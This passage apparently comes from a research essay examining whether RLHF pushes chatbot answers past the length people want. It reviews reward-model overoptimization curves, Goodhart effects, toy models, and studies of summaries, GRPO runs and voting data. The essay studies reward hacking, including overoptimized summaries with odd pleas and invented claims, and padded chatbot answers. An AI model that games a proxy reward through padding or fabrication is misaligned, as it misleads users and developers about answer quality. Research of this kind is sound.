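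Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who regularly revises the proxy can keep gaining from it, if each revision covers the attributes that matter most at that point and the machine wastes no resources and doesn't move too far between revisions. The mortgage reader cares more about extra information than reading time when the answer is 100 words long, but more about reading time when it is 600. Choices between short answers are therefore a reasonable guide to the next small increase in length, but developers need new comparisons to revise the reward model before going much further.

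The controlled answers of 100 to 1,600 words described earlier could be used to test this. Researchers could train one reward model on comparisons of answers up to 200 words and another on the same number of comparisons across all lengths. They could then score answers to new questions and see whether each model's score peaks where raters begin to choose the shorter answer. If only the score from the model trained on short answers didn't peak there, the cause would be a lack of comparisons between long answers. If neither score peaked there, the models would probably be relying on length as a shortcut. If the model trained on all lengths matched the raters' choices but people who had used the answers still found them too long, more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the raters' choices wouldn't reflect how length affects people who use the answers.

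## Overoptimization curves and what they say about length

The fourth premise is that training pushes answers past the length raters prefer. If it does, raters' approval of a model's answers should rise early in training and then fall, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers have measured curves with this shape, but the curves plot quality against the amount of optimization rather than answer length, so they are only indirect evidence about length.

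### A reward model in place of the raters

Each point on such a curve requires many comparisons, which are expensive to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. Its score is the *gold reward*, the standard against which they checked the proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues used the same kinds of prompts and starting models as the InstructGPT work. Their gold model was Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Gao's team had a language model write 100,000 pairs of answers and, in each pair, marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labeled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or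 PPO, and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

The gold score alone determined which answer was preferred, so the preferences had none of the carelessness or inconsistency of human ratings. The proxies could still be wrong because they were smaller than the gold model and had learned from a limited set of answers.

To describe the results, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL distance, $d$. Moving a model twice as far from its start costs roughly four times as many nats, so $d$ grows roughly in line with the size of the change. They set the starting model's average score to zero and found that the gold reward $R$ closely followed

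$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. A larger $a$ makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger $b$ makes it start falling sooner.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats. Its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start. The researchers say it probably doesn't hold near that point, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

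Both formulas peak where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
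| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gains are gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| KL distance there, compared with the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

One chart in the paper labels $a/(2b)$ as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the position of the maximum. After its peak, gold reward falls more gradually under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. If it peaks at 10 nats, it stays above its starting value until about 74 nats under reinforcement learning, compared with 40 under the best-of-n formula.

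Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved along the curve but didn't raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this result.

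### Selecting for luck and leaving the familiar range

A proxy can disappoint without ever doing harm. Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer, $\hat{X}$, is the answer's true quality, $X$, plus an unrelated random error, $Z$. The answer with the highest score will usually be a good answer that was also lucky in its error. This is *regressional Goodhart*. If quality and error are both normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is

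$$E[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

When errors vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Half of each gain in score is error on average, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors, and approximately for small errors that never exceed a fixed size. Under these assumptions, gold reward can't fall as the proxy rises, so the falls they measured must have another cause.

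One possibility is that the errors are of a different kind, in which a few answers get enormous scores by mistake. The hardest selection will pick out those answers, though their quality may be only average. But Gao and colleagues think *extremal Goodhart* is mainly responsible. As optimization continues, the model writes answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the relationship between proxy and quality breaks down. Their example of this form of Goodhart's law was a reward model that scores longer answers higher without limit. They suggest that $b$ mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, while regressional Goodhart makes $a$ smaller than the early slope of the proxy reward. They also note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes a similar failure.

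Their other example involving length, in which informative answers happen to be longer, illustrates *causal Goodhart*. They expect the curve in that case to look much as it does under regressional Goodhart. The shape of a curve can therefore help distinguish between explanations. If length were useless but harmless, gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy. Gold reward would fall only if longer answers were worse or something else about the answers deteriorated.

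### Length in a toy model

The mortgage rater example shows how extremal Goodhart would produce curves like these if only length changed. The numbers below are invented and don't come from Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Suppose that a starting model answers her question at lengths that are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 100. (About 2% of these lengths would be negative, but this barely affects the result.) The reward model has learned the straight line from the earlier example, so its score rises by 1 for every 100 words. At 200 words, the value she places on an answer rises at the same rate, so the reward model is right to score a slightly longer answer higher. However, she likes 400 words best, and the reward model's score keeps rising past that length.

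The developer now maximizes the score minus $\beta$ times the KL distance. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each length by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi(L) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(L)\; e^{r(L)/\beta}$$

No other distribution of lengths earns a higher average score for the same KL distance. For a normal distribution and a straight-line score, this factor moves the mean by $100/\beta$ words and leaves the standard deviation at 100. The KL distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference between their means, divided by twice the variance:

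$$\text{KL} = \frac{(\text{change in mean length})^2}{2 \times 100^2}$$

Rearranging this shows that the mean length grows by $141.4d$ words, since $\sqrt{2} \times 100 = 141.4$. The proxy reward therefore rises by $1.414d$. The rater's value depends on the squared gap between an answer's length and 400 words. The spread of lengths lowers her average value by the same amount before and after training, so only the mean matters for the change:

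$$\text{change in value} = \frac{200^2 - (200 - 141.4d)^2}{200^2} = 1.414d - 0.5d^2$$

| $\beta$ | Mean length | KL distance | Gain in proxy reward | Change in rater's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 words | 0.5 nats | 1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 400 words | 2 nats | 2 | +1 |
| 0.33 | 500 words | 4.5 nats | 3 | +0.75 |
| 0.25 | 600 words | 8 nats | 4 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 800 words | 18 nats | 6 | -3 |

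Her value peaks when the average answer has 400 words. It falls back to its starting level at 600 words and is well below that at 800, although the proxy reward rises steadily throughout.

The two terms of the formula correspond to the two parts of the middle position. The positive term, $1.414d$, represents her sound preference for a longer answer and equals the gain in proxy reward. The negative term, $-0.5d^2$, represents the error that builds up as the line continues past the lengths she compared. The error cancels less than 4% of the gain when the mean length has grown by 14 words, to 214, but all of it when the mean reaches 600 words.

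We would expect the curve to rise and then fall if the rater wants somewhat longer answers but not much longer ones. If her preference levelled off but never reversed, like the saturating rater's, her average value would rise towards a ceiling and stay there. If she wanted shorter answers from the start, her average value would fall immediately.

The result has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with $a = 1.414$ and $b = 0.5$, and the peak is again at $a/(2b)$. Best-of-n comes close to the ideal solution here. Picking the longest of 16 answers gives an average of about 377 words, compared with 392 for the ideal solution at the same KL distance. Picking the longest of 1,000 gives about 524 words, so n must increase greatly to push answers far beyond her best length.

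The toy model does not reproduce the fitted formula for reinforcement learning, even though its solution is the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. PPO needed far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Part of the reason may be that training also changes things that don't affect the reward. For example, a model that starts writing "home loan" instead of "mortgage" adds KL distance without making its answers longer or better. PPO might therefore need far more than 2 nats to reach 400 words.

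Gao and colleagues also calculate what would happen if developers trained in $k$ equal stages and collected fresh comparisons for each. They assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances add up. Each stage then adds $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, for a total of

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Under these assumptions the peak moves to $k$ times its previous distance. That is probably too optimistic for length, because $a$ should shrink as answers approach the best length. When the mortgage rater compares answers of around 300 words, her preference for a longer one is half as steep as at 200, and at 400 it is gone. New comparisons would help by showing that further length adds less and less, which would flatten the fitted line.

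### What a falling gold reward leaves open

The toy model shows that excessive length could produce curves like those of Gao and colleagues, but not that it was the cause of theirs. Their curves average over all the changes that optimization makes to an answer. Any other feature with a best level, such as the number of headings or the amount of flattery, could replace length in the toy model and give the same formula.

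It's also doubtful that their gold reward could detect excessive length. The gold model is a reward model that Ouyang and colleagues fitted to human choices, so, under the third premise, it may not have learned the point at which raters stop preferring longer answers. If so, a proxy could copy the mistake, and gold reward would keep rising even if the language model wrote far too much. The measured fall would then come from other problems, and the curves would understate how much people dislike the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, including cases in which an answer only appears to be what the rater asked for.

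One of their examples shows how unreliable the gold model can be. They asked a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected answers with a small proxy of 12 million parameters.

| Answers to choose from | Selected answer | Words | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused paragraph about mussels and clams | 49 | -0.19 | -0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
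| 100 | A sentence about a tornado | 22 | 0.90 | -0.34 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about a pothole | 25 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the tornado answer far above the sponge answer, the sort of error that makes gold reward fall. But the gold model also scored a long-winded wrong answer, the pothole, above the correct two-word one. Length wasn't the only influence on the scores, since the longest answer in the table scored lowest on both scales. Gao and colleagues caution that results for single questions are much noisier than the averages.

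Researchers could test directly whether length causes a decline after the peak. They could take answers from a model trained past its peak, have an editor shorten them to the average length at the peak without removing useful content, and ask people to compare them with the model's answers from the peak. If the shortened answers did as well, excess length would explain the decline. If they still lost, something else must have gone wrong with the writing.

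### Summaries that people stopped liking

Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of their summarization model against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked human labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimization, they liked them much less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the summaries less as the reward model's scores rose.

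Halving the penalty in these runs from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL distance fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats. The toy model predicts a fourfold increase, so it is roughly right about how sensitive training is to this setting. A developer who weakens the penalty slightly too much could go far past the peak.

The most heavily optimized summaries, at about 250 nats, were bad in ways that had little to do with length. The 48-token limit left them little room to grow. Stiennon and colleagues call them "clearly long", but also low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies. Many accuse somebody of doing something "stubbornly", misspell "postpones" in the same way, describe some negative effect and end with a crude plea for change.

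Length played only a small part in the failure of these summaries. The human-written summary about wanting to learn gymnastics has 17 words, and the overoptimized one has 34, including an invented claim about academic progress. For a complaint about a broken fridge, the human summary has 28 words and the overoptimized one has 32. For a dispute over a roommate's rent, the overoptimized summary is about eight words shorter than the human one. All three overoptimized summaries are nearly unreadable, and matching the length of the human ones wouldn't fix them.

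The pleas may come from a quirk of the reward model. Most of the Reddit posts in the training data asked for advice, often about relationships, so a good summary often ended with a question. To test for this, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A later reward model of the same size preferred the altered summaries about two-thirds of the time. It had apparently learned to associate requests for help with good summaries, much as a reward model can learn to associate length with them.

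The larger of Stiennon and colleagues' final reward models also overrated length somewhat, even among short summaries. In the editing experiment described earlier, labelers preferred 76% of the shortened summaries to the originals, but the model rated only 66% of them above the originals. For lengthened summaries, the two figures were almost the same. But the strange phrases and invented claims are a more obvious reason for the labelers' disapproval.

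### Chatbot answers that got longer, then shorter

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested chatbot answers, which had more room to get longer. AlpacaFarm is a set of tools that uses language models to imitate human feedback cheaply. To check it, the researchers also trained models on the choices of 16 selected crowdworkers, who compared answers to about 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers then compared the trained models' answers to 805 other instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

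As the proxy reward rose, the trained models won more of these comparisons at first and then fewer. The starting model won 44% of the time, and the best PPO model won 55%. PPO did best after 40 to 80 training steps, and best-of-n did best with n around 16. How much best-of-n declined after that is unclear, because the paper gives a win rate of 51% for best-of-16 in one table and 50.7% for best-of-1,024 in another.

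Dubois and colleagues also report how long the answers were, so we can compare the decline in human approval with the change in length.

| Model trained on human choices | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|
| Before optimization | 278 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 |
| Best-of-4 | 479 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 |

PPO more than doubled the length of the answers by step 40. After that they became shorter, and by step 200, well past the peak in human approval, they had lost over a quarter of their length, so growing length can't explain why people liked the later PPO answers less. If the crowdworkers still wanted long answers, the shortening may have contributed to the decline in approval.

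The best-of-n results fit the middle position better, since answers kept getting longer beyond the best value of n. But best-of-128 answers, which were past the best-of-n peak, had almost the same average length, about 680 characters, as PPO answers at 40 steps, when PPO was doing well. If answers of that length were simply too long for these instructions, PPO should have done badly too. The comparison isn't exact, because one model might write long answers only to questions that need them, while another with the same average length adds a paragraph to every answer.

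These answers were also short by current standards, averaging 680 characters, or roughly 110 words. PRISM's participants often asked for more detail when answers were close to that length. Dubois and colleagues found that the crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. It would be surprising if most of their questions were best answered in as few as 110 words.

One pair of answers shows how a longer answer can be both more useful and less reliable. Asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied in ten words that the German people did. The PPO model wrote about 110 words on the city's history, from a medieval trading post to the Cold War. Most readers would probably prefer the longer answer, but it also called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, a mayor. Dubois and colleagues say that such fabrications persisted after training and that they can't tell whether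 their models became more accurate. If further training led to more such errors, people could like the answers less even if they didn't mind the length.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent choices partly cause the decline, and they tested this with their simulated annotators. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% compared with 66%), but was much more consistent than people are. When this judge supplied both the training data and the evaluation, the win rate didn't fall. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO. This is another reason not to substitute a model's gold reward for human judgement.

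The researchers then used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and reversed some of their choices at random. The best-of-n win rate kept rising with n when no choices were reversed, but rose and then fell when a quarter were. The proof that random error never makes gold reward fall does not apply here, because it concerns normally distributed errors in the score itself. Random reversals in the training data leave the reward model with less information about what raters want, and its resulting errors can follow patterns that a language model learns to exploit.

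The simulated annotators in this pool chose the longer answer 64% of the time, about as often as the crowdworkers did. Their preference for length was not enough on its own to make the win rate fall, because the win rate kept rising when none of their choices were reversed. However, the same annotators also judged the results, and nobody knows whether there is a length past which they like answers less. If there isn't, this experiment could not have detected answers that people would find too long.

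## Does training overshoot the length raters would endorse?

The fourth premise is a claim about particular trained models. Testing it requires knowing both how long a model's answers are and whether people would choose shorter answers of the same quality from that model. Length is easy to measure, and answers became much longer during training in several recent studies. Most of these studies used other language models as judges, however, so they provide better evidence about length than about what people would endorse.

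### Runs that doubled the length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B against a reward model. They tested it on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts with a language model as judge. Training doubled the average answer length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 (roughly 900 words to 1,750). A second version, trained with a modified reward, averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher.

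The ordinary run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that judges each answer against others to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, eight in these chat experiments, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each one:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

$R$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences in reward can have a large effect when all eight rewards are nearly equal.

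For the second version, Li and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$R_{\text{rescaled}} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pressure. A prompt that draws long answers has a high average, so the method doesn't apply the same limit to every prompt.

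With the $\alpha$ of 0.00133 used for chat, an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. This small difference matters because of how Li and colleagues calculated $R$. They took the answer's lead over a reference answer, in reward-model points, and passed it through the logistic function, which flattens as it approaches 1. The leads below are invented to show the effect. In each pair, the longer answer is twice the average length, and the reward model scores it one point higher.

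| Answer | Lead over the reference | Reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leads: average length | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7301 |
| Small leads: twice the length | 2 | 0.8808 | 0.8785 |
| Large leads: average length | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.9978 |
| Large leads: twice the length | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9970 |

When both answers are only slightly ahead of the reference, the extra point adds far more than the extra length takes away, and the longer answer wins. When both are well ahead, the extra point adds almost nothing, and the shorter answer wins. This may help explain why answers in the rescaled run grew at first and then shrank, while those in the ordinary run grew throughout. Li and colleagues explain more generally that multiplying by the factor, instead of subtracting a penalty, makes the pressure on length increase with the reward.

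They repeated the experiment with a smaller model and tested both models on AlpacaEval, a second set of prompts with an automatic judge.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B at the start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| After GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| After GRPO with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B at the start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
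| After GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| After GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The larger model gained 13.4 points on Arena-Hard-Auto with ordinary GRPO and 15.6 with rescaling, so it could improve without longer answers. The double-length answers from ordinary GRPO scored no higher even though the scores aren't corrected for length and language models acting as judges often favour longer answers.

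The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, so they estimate win rates at equal length. On this measure, ordinary GRPO slightly improved the larger model but lowered the smaller one's score from 40.1 to 33.9. Because the estimate removes the credit for length, and some of that credit may have been for useful content, the fall doesn't show that the judge disliked the long answers. Still, there is some reason to prefer the corrected scores. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the correction brought AlpacaEval's results closer to the ranking on Arena. If Arena's voters rewarded length as strongly as the automatic judge does, the correction should have made the match worse.

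These results are good evidence that the extra thousand tokens were unnecessary. They are weaker evidence that people would object to the extra length, since no people compared the answers and the two runs may have changed the writing in other ways. It is also unclear what length readers would prefer. The model began at about 900 words, far above the 57-word median in PRISM. If readers would prefer fewer than 900 words for these prompts, even the rescaled version overshoots. But many of the prompts are demanding and may warrant long answers.

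The reward model in these runs belongs to the Skywork family. *One Bias After Another* found little correlation between length and the scores Skywork models gave to ordinary answers, yet training against a Skywork model doubled the length of answers. The versions may differ, but a weak correlation in a sample of answers evidently doesn't guarantee that answers will stay the same length under optimization. Training can push a model toward the kinds of long answer that score well, even if long answers in general do not.

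### Growth up to the limit

In the GRPO runs, training ended while answers were still growing. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, using PPO without a KL penalty. Its answers approached the generation limit of 512 tokens. Adding a KL penalty kept them shorter.

As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. In the PPO runs, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward rose, so answers were getting longer as measured quality declined. The fourth premise predicts this pattern, but the 512-token limit may also have contributed. An answer that reaches the limit can stop mid-sentence, and a judge might mark it down for being incomplete rather than long.

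Dai and colleagues also ran a version with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of human raters. PPO's answers won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model's answers after 79 training steps, and 46.8% after 158. The paper calls this decline severe, but four percentage points is modest, and it is unclear whether the paper's length measurements come from this run.

Their remedy is more informative about why answers grow. They trained the reward model to predict the text in its training data as well as score it. This let them identify tokens that almost never appeared in a similar context in those data, and they made the language model avoid them. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when answers contained no such tokens, but on only 58.1% when they did.

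Although the remedy has no term for length, the trained model's answers stayed shorter than PPO's, and they beat the starting model's answers 61.5% of the time in the GPT-4o test. This supports the explanation that reward models fail on answers unlike any they were trained on, and that this failure causes some of the excess length. But the method screens individual tokens, so it might miss an answer that is too long but consists of ordinary sentences.

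Length can also grow when training doesn't use human ratings. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with a reward for the correct final answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, ordinary GRPO increased the model's output from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 without changing its accuracy of 92.1%. With rescaling, the model reached 94.0% in 1,764 tokens. On harder competition problems, however, ordinary GRPO made the output somewhat shorter. Most of this text is working, which users may never read, so it isn't quite comparable to a long chatbot answer. Still, the MATH500 result is a reason not to attribute every increase in length to human raters.

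### Simple questions

Overshooting should be easiest to recognise when a short answer is clearly enough. Borisov and colleagues built a test that contains only such prompts: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code or a command, and 60 inputs that are empty, meaningless or too vague to answer, such as "fix this". The minimal sufficient answer to these last inputs is usually a short request for clarification.

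The test covered 76 models available at the end of 2025. Each model's overall score was the average of its median excess characters in the three categories. These scores varied by an order of magnitude across models. Results for four OpenAI models, all among the ten least wordy, show how much the type of prompt matters.

| Model | Vague or empty input | Factual question | One-line code | Average |
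|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| o3 | 96.5 | 47 | 109.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of these, came first out of all 76. This counts against any simple claim that training on human preferences makes chatbots long-winded, because OpenAI trained this model that way too. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this small among 57 models could easily be due to chance.

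Readers may welcome some of this extra text. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". The sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer, close to GPT-5.2's median excess on factual questions, and few readers would call it too long. Three newer models from other companies added the planet's diameter and comparisons with other planets, and two of them put these in lists. Some readers would welcome one of those facts and others would want none.

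Borisov and colleagues can't say how many, because raters didn't set the minimum. The introduction describes it as the shortest answer that raters still consider sufficient, but the researchers produced it by editing each answer down through internal review. They didn't ask users to choose between the minimal answers and the longer ones. They also tested the models through a programming interface, without the instructions that companies add in their own chatbots, which may include guidance on length.

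The evidence of overshoot is most suggestive for vague inputs. GPT-5.2's median answer to these was 190 characters, or about 30 words, longer than a request for clarification. If someone types only "help", most of what a chatbot can add to such a request is guesswork. However, thirty words take little time to read, and a list of likely problems might save the user a step. The test shows that many models write more than they need to, and for some prompts that is probably more than people want, but it doesn't measure how long people want the answers to be.

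### Voters still choose the longer answer

On average, voters choose the longer answer. If training had pushed answers beyond the length people want, voters should be choosing the shorter one by now. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes about 80,000 votes cast between February 2025 and May 2026 on compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture site where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The study is mainly about response times, but it also estimates that an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often.

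The estimate compares votes on the same pair of models in the same month, so it doesn't simply reflect better models writing more. By the same estimate, doubling an answer's length raises its win rate by about 9.6 percentage points. A model would then win roughly 60% of its votes against an otherwise equally good rival that writes half as much, a lead of about 68 Elo points.

Rankings can correct for this by adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. Arena's version, called style control, also adjusts for formatting such as headings and lists. In the example, the correction would remove the whole 68-point lead. It changes only the ranking, though, and the comparison test uses the votes.

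By that test, the preference for longer answers on compar:IA is evidence against the strict version of the middle position. If people pick the longer answer when they see both, training that lengthens answers gives them what they choose. Caoui's estimates from Arena are also evidence against it, since the average taste for length was positive for every topic.

This evidence has two gaps, so the strict version could still be true. First, Chen and colleagues estimate one effect for all lengths, so their model, like Caoui's, could miss a reversal of that effect among the longest answers. A reversal is most likely in the answers that training has lengthened the most.

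Second, voters can only choose between the answers that the models write, while a careful comparison test needs a range of shorter ones. If most popular chatbots were trained similarly, a voter may compare a 900-word answer with an 1,100-word one and never see a good 300-word answer. The shorter answer may also come from a model with less knowledge of the subject or one that stopped too early, in which case a vote against it doesn't show a preference for length.

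### What voters say about their choice

A further experiment on compar:IA raises doubts about how far a vote reflects the text. To save money, the site stored earlier answers. When a model had recently answered the same question, the site sometimes reused one of its stored answers, picked at random. Stored answers appeared in full after a median of 0.3 seconds, while new ones appeared gradually over a median of 4.3 seconds.

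Among answers to the same question, appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These won 57% of the time when visitors watched them appear gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

Voters gave reasons that sounded like judgements of the content. When a text arrived in a block, they were 23.2 points less likely to call it complete and 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial, although the text was the same. Evaluators of padded conference reviews similarly mistook repetition for better coverage. So if a voter says she chose the longer answer because it was more complete, her explanation is weak evidence that it was more complete. She may be right, since longer answers often contain more, but she would probably give the same reason if something else had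 impressed her.

The study only partly supports the idea that people reward visible effort and that a long answer looks like more work as it appears on screen. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer than usual for their length won no more often. If voters do reward apparent effort, they don't judge it by time alone.

### Costs that a vote leaves out

Defenders of the looser version can accept that people vote for long answers and still argue that votes don't reflect drawbacks people notice only when they use the answer. The best evidence for such a drawback, waiting time, comes from the same French site.

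Chen and colleagues measured how slow each answer was compared with others of the same length from the same model. Slow answers had no detectable advantage or disadvantage in the votes. But visitors were less likely to ask a second question after a slow first exchange. Overall, 23.1% asked one, and that share fell by about 1.3 points each time the wait doubled. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of exchanges. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

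Slow answers might also be answers to unusual questions, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only delays caused by congestion. When a model was slow for other visitors on a given day, it was usually slow for any one visitor too, whatever they asked. The estimated effect was about the same, though less certain. The researchers also examined 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations in which users did not vote on answers. There too, congestion made people less likely to continue the conversation.

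A vote compares two answers, so if both are slow, the visitor still picks the better one and the site records nothing about the wait. The same could happen with length. If the mortgage rater sees two 700-word answers, she will choose between them on other grounds, and her vote won't show that she wanted 400 words. But if one answer has 600 words and the other 700, she picks the shorter one 78% of the time, so votes can show that answers are too long when their lengths differ. If voters keep favouring the longer answer, there must be another explanation, such as that they skim and never have to find anything in the text.

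The study doesn't measure the burden of length itself, since it adjusts for length before it measures slowness, but we can roughly estimate the effect of the added wait. In WildChat, doubling a reply's length went with about 53% more time to produce it. If this extra wait has the same effect as on compar:IA, it would lower the share of visitors who ask a second question by about three-quarters of a percentage point. That effect is small, and the estimate may be too high because people can start reading a long answer while the rest is still appearing. The estimate also leaves out the larger burden of reading the extra text.

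A drop in follow-up questions would not show whether answers had become too long. Users might stop asking because a long answer tired them or because it told them everything they needed, and a short answer might prompt more questions only because it left something out. Requests to shorten an answer would be clearer evidence. These were rarer than requests for more in PRISM, but PRISM's answers were far shorter than those in recent training runs.

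Li and colleagues' two trained versions of Qwen3-8B could supply the missing comparison. They share a set of prompts and a reward model, but one writes twice as much as the other. Researchers could show people both answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They could then give other people just one of the answers to use for a task and ask whether it was too long. An editor would need to check that the shorter answers contained the same useful points, so that people weren't choosing between different advice.

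If voters preferred the shorter answers, ordinary GRPO would have overshot according to the comparison test, and the strict version would hold for that run. If voters preferred the longer answers but the people who used them found them too long, only the looser version would hold. If both groups were content with 1,750 words, the fourth premise would be false for that run, even if a developer who pays for every token found the extra text wasteful.

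## What the position implies for correcting length

If a developer removes all influence of length from a reward model, the effect should depend on which of the three views of the preference for longer answers is correct. If the preference is an error, users should lose only padding. If it is sound at every length, answers should get worse everywhere. If the middle position is correct, answers should get worse where they are still shorter than readers want and better where training has already made them too long.

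Raters' own choices are a poor test of these predictions. Even if their preference for longer answers were pure error, a reward model that ignored length would predict their choices less accurately, because it would no longer reproduce that error. A better test would be whether the answers are correct, or whether people who used them found them too short.

### Setting the difference in length to zero

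AlpacaEval, the set of 805 prompts mentioned earlier, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit the judge's verdicts with

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

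Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ stand for the general quality of the chatbot and the baseline, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of prompt $x$, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ for how strongly that difficulty affects each. The lengths of the two answers are $L_m$ and $L_b$, the standard deviation of their difference is $s$, and the weight on length is $\phi_{m,b}$. Because tanh flattens out, a length difference of one standard deviation already produces 76% of the largest possible effect. As in Stiennon and colleagues' regression for summaries, the correction sets the two lengths equal. Averaging the resulting probabilities over all prompts gives the corrected win rate.

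The length term can level off but never decrease, so the regression has no best length. Like the regression for summaries, it doesn't separate extra words from the useful content they may contain, so it can remove credit for both.

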